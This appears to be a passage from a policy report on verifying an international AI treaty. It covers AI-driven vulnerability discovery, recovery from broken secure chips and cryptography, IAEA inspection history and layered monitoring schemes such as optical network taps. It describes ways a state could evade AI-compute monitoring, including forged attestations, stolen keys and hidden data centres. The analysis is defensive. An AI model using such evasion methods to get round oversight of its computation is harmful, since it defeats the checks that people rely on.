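| Clean checks | Highest plausible violation rate if every check works | If a check catches one violation in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | about 100% |
| 300 | about 1% | about 10% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 1% |

With the weaker check, a Prover could cheat almost every time and still produce thirty clean results. If a check can't detect the violation at all, repeating it doesn't help. Even if all 851 American inspections under the INF treaty had found no violations, they would have provided no evidence about unlisted sites.

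The number of years without a known break is a poor substitute for the number of checks. The Xbox One's twelve years without a known break might represent thousands of serious attempts, or a few people repeatedly trying the same obvious methods, and the formula gives very different limits in the two cases.

### The surge in software flaws in 2026

In 2026 AI models greatly increased the effort spent looking for flaws, mostly in software that had been in use for years, which makes the year a natural experiment in how counts respond to scrutiny. Microsoft's monthly security update covered about 100 flaws before June. October's covered 1,415, according to *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), a post from Talos, Cisco's security research unit. The increased scrutiny is a more likely explanation for the rise than a fourteenfold decline in the security of Microsoft's products.

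The total for all software also jumped. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded flaws by November 13, 2026. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, recorded 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the 2026 discoveries to people using AI, according to Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*. Some of the rise comes from changes in record-keeping. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* notes that GitHub and VulnCheck had expanded their cataloguing and added old flaws that nobody had recorded at the time.

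VulnCheck also tracks which flaws attackers have used. Cornelißen gives its figure for 2026 as 1,363, or about 1.4% of the total, a share that VulnCheck calls stable. If the share did stay the same as the total rose from 48,150 to 100,222, the number of flaws attackers used roughly doubled, from about 670 to about 1,400. The flaws that AI finds are not all trivial either. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* reports that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws attributed to AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws.

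How fast the number of exploited flaws grew depends on who counts and what they include:

- VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* found 884 flaws whose first evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* gives VulnCheck's narrower figure of 422, which covers only flaws published that year. Measured against 884, the 1,363 is a rise of 54% and the exploited share fell. Measured against 422, the number more than tripled and the share rose.
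- Talos reports that recorded flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%.
- Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*.

The increase is fairly certain because all three counts show it, but the exact share of flaws that are exploited is less certain. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the total registered, because more organisations may now register flaws, which raises the total without adding to the lists of exploited ones.

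Those lists depend on scrutiny too. In November VulnCheck set up decoy servers running OpenEMR, a medical records program, and saw attackers use eight flaws in it. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports that the US government's list contained none of them. Decoys would probably miss targeted spying, as would the traffic recordings from before Heartbleed's announcement.

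### Companies that searched harder

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison. In April, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a small group of large American organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Chinese and Russian companies could not get. The companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese and Russian companies. A ranking by known flaws would have placed them lower because they had a better tool for finding flaws.

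The share of these companies' flaws that attackers used within a month fell by about two thirds, while the number used did not change. Mosk thinks defenders were finding flaws before attackers could. That may be right, but much of the fall comes from companies disclosing more flaws. If a company discloses two and a half times as many and attackers use the same number, the share drops by 60%. The unchanged number is more informative than the share, because it suggests that publishing so many extra flaws did not help attackers much.

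The programme also shifted the attention of outside researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws and did not have the model. Those who had worked only on the favoured companies' code now reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. The other companies' counts rose because more researchers were examining their products.

Mosk cautions that Anthropic did not choose the companies at random, that the Chinese ones follow different disclosure rules, and that disclosures don't show how many flaws exist.

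Publication varied as much as effort did. By November 2 Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in open-source software listed 37,966 findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calculates that Anthropic had made 19.4% of them public and marked 217 as fixed. A count of the search's results could therefore be 217 or nearly 38,000, depending on whether it includes only fixed flaws or every finding. Some findings were not security flaws. The developers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger also omits flaws that partner companies quietly fix in their own products.

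In two months the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two to 1,670. VulnCheck had warned that other people would find the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending. Such duplicates would be useful for an overlap estimate only if the maintainers had checked all the findings and somebody knew how many flaws the other searchers had found.

### Whether searching uses up the flaws

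A burst of discoveries would be good news if it left few flaws to find. Lbath and colleagues describe whether it does as an open question. One earlier study found no clear depletion of flaws in mature software, while another found a decline in OpenBSD, an operating system, after years of audits. Lbath and colleagues found that reports of severe flaws at least a decade old were several times as frequent in 2026 as before, which fits the idea that AI is working through a backlog.

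Talos expects the surge to level off for this reason. Its precedent is the format string flaw, a type of programming mistake. Researchers recognised the type in 2000, found more of these flaws each year until 2005, and then found fewer (Hinton 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). The analogy is reasonable for old code, but programmers keep writing new code.

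*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models how the number of hidden flaws changes as programmers add new ones and searchers find existing ones. In a simplified version, each year programmers add $a$ flaws and searchers find a fraction $f$ of the hidden ones. The number of hidden flaws settles at $a/f$, where additions equal discoveries.

If programmers add 100 flaws a year and searchers find 10% of the hidden flaws each year, the number of hidden flaws settles at 1,000. If AI then raises the share found to 20%, searchers find 200 flaws in the first year. As the number of hidden flaws shrinks towards 500, the yearly count falls back to about 100, even though the software now contains half as many hidden flaws as before. If counts fall in 2027, it could mean that software has become much safer, or just that people are searching less hard.

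Under the model, a design that never changes is an advantage for a treaty device. Nobody adds new flaws to it, so repeated searches should eventually find all the flaws that the searchers' methods can detect, even if nobody can repair those in its circuits. Data-centre software that changes every month would keep gaining new flaws.

### Fairer comparisons

The cost of the cheapest known attack is more useful than the number of attacks. Chuang and colleagues forged attestations with equipment costing under $1,000, so a Prover with the same access can too, however many other researchers tried and failed. More searching can only lower the cost of the cheapest known attack, so a low cost is strong evidence against a device, but a high one may not last. The price of equipment for such attacks, for example, has fallen from about $170,000. Costs are comparable only if they cover the same expenses,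 and Roche's €10,000 of equipment doesn't include two years of work. Pesoli and Errico (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, complain that headlines about flaws found by AI rarely consider costs.

The time a known flaw went undetected sets a minimum for how long flaws can stay hidden. The timing leak in Infineon's chips shows that certifiers can miss a flaw for about 14 years. It doesn't show how long flaws typically stay hidden, because those not yet found aren't in the sample. Lbath and colleagues cite an older finding that attacks using undisclosed flaws lasted 312 days on average before disclosure. Counting attacks that nobody has noticed yet would probably raise that average.

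The fairest test gives the same attackers the same time, money and access to each system. Battering RAM used one cheap type of device to defeat both Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, so neither can be called stronger on the grounds that fewer people had attacked it. Anthropic's model greatly weakened HAWK but not the full AES cipher. That result is better evidence about the two designs than their ages are, although the two attacks may not have involved equal effort.

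To compare secure chips with inspectors, states would need to run an exercise. They could give one team a fixed budget and six months to run a forbidden training job at a site that relies on secure chips, then repeat the exercise at a site that relies on inspectors. They could also hide a known number of AI chips and measure how often inspectors find them, which would supply the missing $c$ in the formula for clean checks. Organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American military research agency DARPA, similarly planted flaws in open-source software for the contestants' systems to find. If inspectors found 30 of 40 hidden racks of chips, their catch rate would be about 75%, but a government with years to prepare would probably hide its racks better than the organisers of an exercise.

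## Recovery after a break

Once a failure is known, somebody has to repair the fault, withdraw trust from whatever it exposed and recheck past claims. Both sides must then be willing to rely on the system again. The speed of recovery has depended on who could order the changes as well as on the engineering.

| Failure | What had to change | Who could order it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, 2014 | Software and keys on each vulnerable server | Each server's operator | Hours to weeks for most software; most keys unchanged after a month |
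| ROCA in Estonia's identity cards, 2017 | Keys on about 760,000 cards | The Estonian government | Seven months |
| Memory encryption in Intel server processors, 2025 | The processors | Each owner, by buying new ones | No repair for existing processors |
| Suspected weakness in 256-bit elliptic curves, 2026 | 340 certificates that vouch for about a quarter of the web | Browser makers | Just over three months, if Google keeps to its plan |
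| Iraq's undeclared plants, 1991 | Inspection practice, then a new agreement with each state | The IAEA's board, then each state | Six years to write the agreement; some states have never joined |
| Russia's 9M729 missile, 2014 | Russia's conduct, or the American accusation | Nobody | Never settled |

### Flaws that an update can't reach

Intel can change part of a processor's behaviour after selling it by distributing new microcode, the low-level instructions that control how the circuits carry out a program. Its response to Foreshadow included new microcode. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes how the company restores trust in its enclaves after a flaw. In February 2026 Intel began this process for the 21st time, and the fifth in two years. Server owners can install some updates while the machine is running, but others come with a new BIOS and need a full restart.

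No update can add version numbers to the memory encryption that WireTap and TEE.fail exploited, because the encryption is built into the chip's hardware, which microcode can't change. Buying newer processors didn't help either. When WireTap became public at the end of September 2025, Phala (2025), which runs a network of enclaves, announced that it would abandon SGX for TDX and Nvidia's Confidential Computing. Four weeks later, Chuang and colleagues published TEE.fail, which works on three newer lines of Intel server processors and undermined both replacements.

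In an illustration by Baker and colleagues, replacing 4 million AI chips that had such a flaw would cost $120 billion, at $30,000 each. At the same price per chip, replacing all 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's estimate would cost about $606 billion. A government facing such a bill would be tempted to argue that the flaw was too hard to exploit, and its rival would have to accept the argument or leave the treaty. Putting the guarantee processor on a removable network card would avoid most of this cost.

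### Patch levels and stolen keys

A remote Verifier needs to know which machines have been patched. Intel's attestations therefore include version numbers for the microcode and other components that protect the enclave. The Verifier's software compares these with an Intel-signed list and returns a status such as "UpToDate" or "OutOfDate".

Updates can also make stolen keys useless. Each processor holds a permanent secret, from which it calculates a different key for each version. If a thief steals the key for version 7 and Intel fixes the flaw in version 8, the thief can still sign reports as version 7, but the Verifier can reject them all. The thief also can't use the old key to calculate the new one.

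If the flaw is in the circuits, however, the thief can steal the version 8 key in the same way. A thief who obtains the permanent secret can also calculate the keys for later versions. In March 2026 a researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies claimed to have extracted a key that protects this secret in Gemini Lake, a family of low-cost processors. Intel (2026) replied that the researcher's machines lacked security updates and had badly configured firmware. Ordinary owners can avoid both problems, but a Prover could deliberately leave one machine unpatched until it obtained the secret.

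Intel can revoke a single processor's certificate if it learns that the processor's key has been stolen, but the thief has no reason to report the theft.

Intel publishes the new list on the day it discloses a flaw, but customers who don't ask for it keep getting the old list for 12 months. The delay gives cloud companies time to update thousands of servers, but a Verifier that kept this default would treat machines with published flaws as up to date for a year. For example, its software would not require the February 2026 fixes until February 2027. The Verifier should ask for the new list at once and agree with the Prover beforehand on how many days each update may take.

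### The end of SGX

Repairs stop when a manufacturer stops supporting the product. In October 2026 Intel announced that its Diamond Rapids server processors will be the last with SGX. *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s while it concentrates on TDX. The article links the change to demand from cloud and AI customers, so the attacks on SGX may not have been the reason.

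SGX will receive less than twenty years of support, whereas the INF treaty lasted 31 years. A long treaty that relied on a commercial enclave would probably need at least one planned replacement, even if nobody broke the enclave.

### Replacing keys after Heartbleed and ROCA

Heartbleed could already have leaked a server's private key, so operators had to update OpenSSL, create a new key, obtain a certificate for it and revoke the old certificate. Durumeric and colleagues followed popular websites that were still vulnerable two days after the announcement. Only 10% replaced their certificates within the next month. Of those, 19% revoked the old certificate and 14% kept the same private key, so the new certificate gave them no protection if that key had leaked.

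Even revocation gave incomplete protection. Many browsers accepted a certificate if they could not reach the service that lists revoked ones, so an attacker who controlled the network could block the check. A Prover controls the network in its own data centre, so a Verifier should reject any attestation whose status it can't confirm.

Estonia did much better with its identity cards. Researchers warned the government about ROCA at the end of August 2017, and the government told the public within a week. The flaw affected about 760,000 cards in a country of 1.3 million people. The chips could also make elliptic-curve signatures, which ROCA did not affect, so cardholders could keep their cards and load new keys over the internet or at a police office. Estonia suspended the weak certificates on November 3 and gave people until the end of March 2018 to update.

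The government had issued every card, knew who held each one and could turn off the old keys even if the holder didn't respond. It still let people use the weak cards for two months after the warning, including to vote online in October's local elections. It judged that shutting down a national system immediately was riskier than an expensive attack that nobody was known to have carried out.

### Signatures and the post-quantum migration

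Governments had planned a slower move to post-quantum cryptography, with signatures late in the schedule. In June 2026, the Office of Management and Budget told American civilian agencies to convert key exchange on their most important systems by 2030, signatures on those systems in 2031 and everything else by 2035 (*Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026). Key exchange came first because an adversary can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later, whereas a forged signature is useful only while somebody still accepts the old method.

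December's disclosure changed this order. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, argues that replacing signatures has become urgent too. SGX and TDX sign their attestations using P-256, one of the 256-bit curves Valsorda suspects. If the suspicion is right, a Prover with enough computing power might forge attestations without tampering with a processor.

Replacing signatures is harder than replacing encryption. Two computers can protect their next conversation as soon as both have the new software. But a computer that accepts both old and new signatures can still accept a forged old one, so someone has to disable the old keys. Valsorda considers authentication secure only once no vulnerable key is trusted.

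Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that, from March 15, 2027, Chrome will reject websites whose certificates depend on a certificate authority with a P-256 key. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, found 340 authority certificates with such keys, belonging to eight organisations, and calculated that 23% of current web certificates depend on them. Google's own certificate authority accounts for about two thirds of that share. Most sites will get a replacement automatically at their next renewal, but the replacements will use larger elliptic curves or RSA, so the web will need a further change to post-quantum signatures.

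Google's decision is also evidence about the undisclosed weakness. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, published on December 2, Hurst doubted Valsorda's reading of the NSA's advice because the agency's earlier guidance had already preferred RSA and the larger curve P-384. After Google's announcement, Hurst wrote that it supported Valsorda's interpretation.

Some equipment can't be upgraded to quantum-resistant encryption. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the NSA warned that certain products on sale today may be impossible to secure later. Otto notes that new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027. The Office of Management and Budget has told civilian agencies to prioritize replacing or retiring systems that cannot support these algorithms.

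A treaty device should therefore be able to change algorithms through secure updates. If it checks updates with the signature method that has just been broken, an attacker can forge one, much as Flame's developers forged a Windows update. Designers could sign updates with SLH-DSA, a slower post-quantum standard whose security relies only on hash functions.

### More findings than fixes

Finding a flaw now often takes less time than getting it fixed. By early November 2026, VulnCheck counted 5,083 flaws that Anthropic had reported to software maintainers, of which only 217, about 4%, were marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. At the average rate of the first seven months, maintainers would need another 13 years to fix the rest.

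That overstates the problem, because many reports were recent, some were mistaken, and maintainers may have fixed flaws without updating the ledger. But volunteers maintain much open-source software, and AI has made the number of reports grow faster than the number of people who can assess them. States could pay engineers to maintain the few programs a treaty depends on.

### How the IAEA repaired its inspections

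Before the IAEA discovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme, its inspectors had concentrated on the material that governments declared. Rockwood argues in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that this limit came from practice, not law. The standard safeguards agreement gave the agency a right and a duty to ensure that safeguards covered all of a state's nuclear material, and its drafters had rejected a proposal to confine inspectors to what the state reported.

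The agency therefore began with powers it already had. In February 1992 its governing board reaffirmed the agency's right to make special inspections and required states to provide design information about new facilities earlier. Inspectors also began to use environmental sampling more regularly, which soon exposed North Korea's false declaration.

Other changes needed more negotiation. According to Mayhew's *Proactive or Reactive*, the agency started a two-year project, Programme 93+2, in December 1993. In 1995 it divided the proposed measures into those it could adopt at once and those that needed new legal authority. The most important immediate change was that inspectors began to assess a country's nuclear activities as a whole instead of assessing each facility separately. The measures that needed new authority became the Model Additional Protocol, which the board approved on May 15,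 1997.

The protocol gives inspectors wider access only in states that choose to sign it. Mayhew explains that governments kept it voluntary to make sure the board would approve it. By about 2021 it was in force in 137 states. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria were among those without it, and Iran had applied it only voluntarily. The protocol was the main repair to the system, but Syria had still not accepted it when Israel bombed Syria's secret reactor in 2007, ten years after the board approved the protocol.

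States benefit from joining because the IAEA can inspect some of their facilities less often if it concludes that they have no undeclared material. Rockwood gives the example of a power reactor that could go from four inspections a year to one.

Governments can also weaken a repair made of agreed procedures. In 2012 Russia began to challenge the agency's practice of assessing each country as a whole. Some critics accepted that inspectors could follow up signs of undeclared work but denied that they could look for such signs. Rockwood replies that people who don't look for something are unlikely to find it, and warns that accepting the critics' argument could return the agency to its pre-1991 methods.

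### A missile dispute with no judge

The INF treaty never recovered from the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile. The treaty's joint commission for such questions met in 2016 and 2017, but it could act only by agreement, so Russia could block any finding against itself. Russia also accused the United States of breaching the treaty with its missile-defence launchers in Romania. Neither side accepted the other's evidence, and inspectors no longer had the right to visit.

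The IAEA's board can vote that a state has violated its agreement even if that state objects. An AI treaty between the United States and China would, like the INF treaty, have no outside judge unless both countries accepted one. They would need one for security breaks as well as treaty violations. If an American company repaired a flaw in its chip, for example, the judge would have to decide whether the repair was good enough for China to trust the chip's reports again.

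### Can a Verifier still trust its old records?

Suppose a Verifier has collected weekly attestations from 10,000 chips for three years, for a total of 1.56 million reports. It then learns that anyone with the right equipment could have extracted the chips' keys throughout that time. A forged report can look exactly like a genuine one, so the Verifier can't tell which are forged by examining them again. Replacing the chips would make new reports trustworthy, but the Verifier still wouldn't know whether any of the earlier ones were forged.

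The answer depends on when the Prover first became able to forge reports, which the Verifier will rarely know. An attack's publication date shows only when everyone could have learned of it. A state laboratory could have found the flaw in Infineon's chips years before Roche did.

The cost of an attack sometimes limits how widely it could have been used. Nemec and colleagues estimated that factoring an Estonian card's 2,048-bit key would have cost about $20,000 on average in 2017. At that price, forging signatures for all 760,000 cards would have cost about $15 billion. Estonia could reasonably assume that nearly all its citizens' earlier signatures were genuine, although a rich attacker could have forged a few important ones. This reasoning helps much less with TEE.fail, because an attacker can reuse the same cheap equipment on many machines.

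Records made before the Prover could forge them remain good evidence, even if anybody could forge similar ones today, provided the Verifier can show when it received them. The two states could exchange a hash of all new records every day. Neither could then add a backdated report to the archive without detection, as long as the hash function remained secure. This would not help with forgeries already in the archive.

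Unsound zero-knowledge proofs create a similar difficulty, because a false proof hides its data as well as a true one does. The Verifier could ask the Prover to prove its old claims again with a repaired system, if the Prover still has the data. But if the old commitment relied on the discrete logarithm problem and the Prover can now solve that problem, it can substitute a different model and prove a true claim about that model instead. To prevent this, the parties could store a second commitment from the start, made by hashing the weights with a secret random number. Hashing even a large model would take minutes, far less time than a second proof.

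The Verifier could use saved snapshots and traffic hashes in the same way, choosing some of the old records and demanding the original data. If the Prover has deleted the data, the Verifier will at least see that it can't produce them. A treaty would have to set how long each side must keep its data, or the Prover could plausibly claim that it deleted them as a matter of routine.

Secrets exposed by a break cannot be made secret again. For example, if an attacker recorded the connection over which a Verifier sent a confidential test, and can now decrypt the recording, the attacker can read the test even after the keys are changed.

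Physical evidence doesn't depend on a key. North Korea could not change how much americium had built up in its plutonium, and almost nineteen years after the air strike, inspectors could still establish what Syria had built. Laboratories can also keep samples and measure them again when better instruments become available.

A state can still remove or bury such evidence, as Syria did for years. Rockwood quotes Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, conceding in the 1990s that no safeguards system could give "absolute assurance" that a state had no undeclared nuclear activities. But inspectors can look for the traces such work would leave. They did so in Iraq before the 2003 invasion and correctly found no sign that the nuclear programme had resumed.

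For AI, the surviving physical evidence would mostly be about how many chips there were and how much electricity they used. It could put an upper limit on the amount of computation, though it could not show which programs ran. If a meter that the Verifier trusts shows that a data centre never drew more than 10 megawatts, the site can't have run many more than 10,000 high-end chips, even if all its attestations were forged.

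## The case for combining the three

Secure chips, cryptography and inspection have all failed against determined adversaries, but often for different reasons. A stolen attestation key lets a Prover lie about what its chips computed, but not about how much electricity they used. Someone who works at a secret plant may defect even if inspectors never see it. Advocates of a fourth position therefore want a treaty to use several methods, chosen so that whatever defeats one leaves the others working.

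The IAEA already does something similar. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the agency compares three kinds of information: what a state reports, what inspectors collect, and what comes from elsewhere, such as news, scientific papers and other governments. North Korea's 1992 declaration lost credibility because the inspectors' dust samples contradicted it.

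### Six layers

Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification for AI. Each layer is a set of similar methods that, if fully built, could complete all four of the Verifier's checks, from confirming declared work to finding hidden data centres. Using three methods to check declared work doesn't make a hidden data centre easier to find.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
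| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign a record of each job | Early versions on sale, probably breakable |
| Network taps, including FlexHEGs | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Pilot projects |
| Physical sensors | Meters record power use, and trusted computers rerun parts of declared jobs to see whether the totals add up | Analysis methods unfinished |
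| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations confidentially | Could start soon |
| Interviews | The Verifier questions staff and looks for inconsistencies | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | States use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | In use |

Cryptography is not a separate layer here, but the technical layers use signatures and hashes throughout. Baker and colleagues treat searches for hidden data centres as a supplement because searches alone are not enough. But the technical layers also need inspectors to check devices for tampering.

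Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent", but they expect that, for now, a Prover could bypass the three technical ones. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes the existing chip features as a patchwork. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware engineering company Amodo, reports on two trials. Amodo is testing network taps and recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks verification equipment and publishes the results, including failures.

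A treaty signed today would therefore rely mostly on people. They could also protect the technical layers, because a Prover that wanted to tamper with thousands of chips would need staff to find the flaw and exploit it, and one of them might report it. Similarly, a Prover that wanted to hide a data centre from satellites by building it under water would have to hire one of the few companies that know how, and someone there might report it.

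A violation is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 76%. With 30 people, it would be 14%. Baker and colleagues warn that AI may shrink these teams by automating their work.

### What the Oxford report found

Harack and colleagues, in their report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, are less confident that staff would report violations. They think whistleblowers could help in open academic research but not in secret military projects, where a government can choose loyal people, hide the forbidden work from everyone else and threaten families. If they are right, a treaty signed today would depend heavily on national intelligence gathering.

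They are still optimistic overall, and find that states could verify many agreements on AI without speculative advances in technology, even on the pessimistic assumptions that developers can train large models across many small data centres and that algorithms improve rapidly. States could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project. They could also verify agreements to share AI chips or knowledge about risks, if the sharing state accepts that the other might misuse them.

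These are the easier agreements. Limits on what data centres compute would still need years of work, and Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify even after that.

Two technical routes have been proposed for data centres. One uses the enclaves in existing chips, and the other adds new devices to the network. Either would produce commitments to the data and programs a Prover used. The Prover would later supply the originals to a neutral data centre that both states had built and guarded, where computers would test them without showing them to either side.

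States could use both routes at once. If a Prover has a 20% chance of defeating one and a 5% chance of defeating the other, and the two chances are independent, it has a 1% chance of defeating both. But both routes use the same kind of neutral data centre and depend on physical monitoring of the machines, so a Prover that corrupted the data centre or the monitoring might not have to defeat each route separately. Harack and colleagues themselves say that unrestricted physical access by a competent state undermines all hardware-based verification.

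### The Glass Perimeter

Other researchers doubt that rival states will ever agree on a chip they both trust. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that nuclear arms-control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya proposes that each side use its own electronics instead. A supporter nicknamed the design the "Glass Perimeter" in 2026 because the two sides' equipment is connected only by glass fibre.

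The proposal builds on the traffic-hashing devices that Cankaya and colleagues had designed for the cables leaving a data centre. It works in four steps:

1. An optical splitter, which is little more than glass fibres fused together, copies the light carrying data into and out of a group of AI servers. It contains no electronics, so both sides can inspect it under a microscope. One copy goes to the Verifier's tap, a simple device that nobody can reprogram.
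2. The tap hashes the traffic and sends out only the hashes. Another splitter gives the Prover a copy, so the Prover can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the tap isn't leaking secrets.
3. The Prover keeps the original data. Later the Verifier picks some hashes at random, and the Prover must bring the matching data into a sealed room in the data centre.
4. Each side has its own computer in the room. Both check the data against the hashes, rerun the AI job and test whether it followed the rules. A result leaves the room only if the two computers agree.

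Cankaya would replace the sealed room with zero-knowledge proofs if they become practical. Until then, cameras, sensors and possibly guards would protect the equipment. Random sampling keeps the work manageable.

This design avoids several failures of earlier schemes. Forging an attestation, as Chuang and colleagues did, would gain the Prover little, because the Verifier reruns the job instead of trusting the chip's report. Neither state has to buy equipment from a supplier that might be compromised, as Crypto AG was. However, the second computer in the sealed room mainly protects the Prover's secrets. A cheating Prover would have its own computer approve a false result, so the Verifier depends on its own equipment to detect cheating. Cankaya suggests building each tap from several simple devices from different suppliers.

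The taps can't help with a hidden data centre, where nobody will have installed them. A state could hide chips as Iraq hid calutrons at Tarmiya. The Prover might also smuggle results out of a declared site by radio or through the power lines, or refuse to admit the guards. Training is harder to check than the use of a finished model, because chips that train a model together exchange far more data than they send outside. Cankaya also concedes that a Prover could build a copy of the whole system and practise on it in secret until an attack worked reliably.

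### How a shared cause weakens every layer

Suppose a treaty has three layers, and each misses 30% of violations. If their failures are unrelated, all three miss the same violation only $0.3^3 = 2.7\%$ of the time.

Now suppose that in 10% of cases a single cause defeats all three. Each layer still misses 30% overall, so in the remaining 90% of cases it must miss a smaller fraction $q$, where

$$0.1 + 0.9q = 0.3, \qquad q \approx 0.222.$$

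The share of violations that all three miss is then

$$0.1 + 0.9q^3 \approx 0.11.$$

That is about four times as many as before, although no single layer has become worse.

| Number of layers | Missed if failures are unrelated | Missed if one cause defeats every layer in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 11.0% |
| 6 | 0.07% | 10.0% |

When layers share a cause of failure, going from three to six barely helps. Reducing the shared cause from 10% of cases to 1% would help much more, because three layers would then miss about 3.5%.

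A crude method can therefore be more useful than a good one if it fails for different reasons from the existing layers. If two layers together miss 14.4% of violations, as in the table, a third layer with the same weakness lowers that to 11.0%. A third layer that misses 60% of violations, but for unrelated reasons, lowers it to 8.7%. Dung and Mai (2025) similarly advise in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that AI safety researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails in different conditions from the others.

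The calculation treats the shared cause as random, but a Prover that finds one can use it for every violation. The 10% is better understood as the chance that the Prover has found a way to defeat all the checks at once. If it has, the Verifier will miss all its violations, and repeating the checks won't help.

### Shared causes in the record

A common supplier or standard is the easiest shared cause of failure to recognise. Infineon's faulty library generated weak keys for both laptops and identity cards, and a forged report from an Intel processor could defeat Nvidia's check. If a treaty's AI chips and network taps both signed their reports using the same elliptic curve, one mathematical discovery could discredit both. States can reduce this risk by using different suppliers and different kinds of cryptography.

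Separate teams can still make the same mistakes. In a 1980s experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that independently written versions of a program failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat of the experiment in which 48 versions, written by AI coding agents using 23 models and three programming languages, also had many failures in common. If American and Chinese engineers both relied on AI to write their monitoring software, the two programs might have the same blind spots.

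A government's control over the site and its staff is probably the most serious shared cause of failure. The Prover can open the chips, tamper with taps and sensors, coach the people the Verifier will interview, and frighten potential whistleblowers. That affects five of the six layers. The sixth, national intelligence, doesn't need the Prover's permission, but agencies may not find out what a data centre is computing.

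A Prover can also remove several layers at once by refusing access. When Iran refused the IAEA access to its bombed nuclear sites, the agency could no longer rely on inspectors, seals or cameras there. A Verifier at least knows when it has been refused access, whereas it may never learn of a secret flaw in its equipment.

Advanced AI might quickly weaken every layer. The same model could look for flaws in chips, network taps and cryptographic software, while automation reduces the number of employees who might report a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI engineers to refuse forbidden work and report it. A Prover could remove that training, but the people who removed it would know about the cheating. AI can also help the Verifier find and repair flaws first, though a Prover needs only one flaw that the Verifier has missed.

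### Cost, intrusion and false alarms

Every layer costs money, which is a fair objection to combining the three. Baker and colleagues say that precise monitoring might need a sensor or tap for every AI chip, so millions of devices would have to be made and installed. A treaty that accepted less precise results could use one sensor per rack of servers. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that optical taps inside a data centre would add 0.2% to 1.5% to its initial cost. The estimate leaves out the guards and the sealed room. For a $10 billion site, the taps would cost $20 million to $150 million, which a government that considers the treaty important could afford.

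Intrusion may be harder to accept. Harack and colleagues note that a combination of methods can threaten a state's security more than any one of them. Even the sealed room could leak information. The Verifier could program its computer to disagree deliberately when it found something of interest, and the missing result would give the Verifier one bit. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree on how many such disagreements to tolerate before investigating.

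More layers also produce more false alarms. If each layer raises a false alarm in 2% of months, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 22% with one layer, 52% with three and 77% with six. The Verifier could choose to act only when at least two of three layers raised an alarm in the same month, which would cut the yearly chance of a false accusation to about 1.4%. But even if the three layers' failures were unrelated, this rule would raise the share of violations missed from 2.7% to 21.6%.

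Advocates reply that verification doesn't have to be perfect to deter cheating. A state that wants to stay in the treaty while breaking it has to remain hidden every time. Cheating is a bad bet if

$$\text{chance of detection} \times \text{cost of being caught} > \text{expected gain}.$$

If a state would lose five times as much from being caught as it hoped to gain from cheating, any chance of detection above 20% should be enough to deter it. This argument fails if the state expects a permanent lead, or if it expects no punishment, as North Korea might reasonably have done in 1993.

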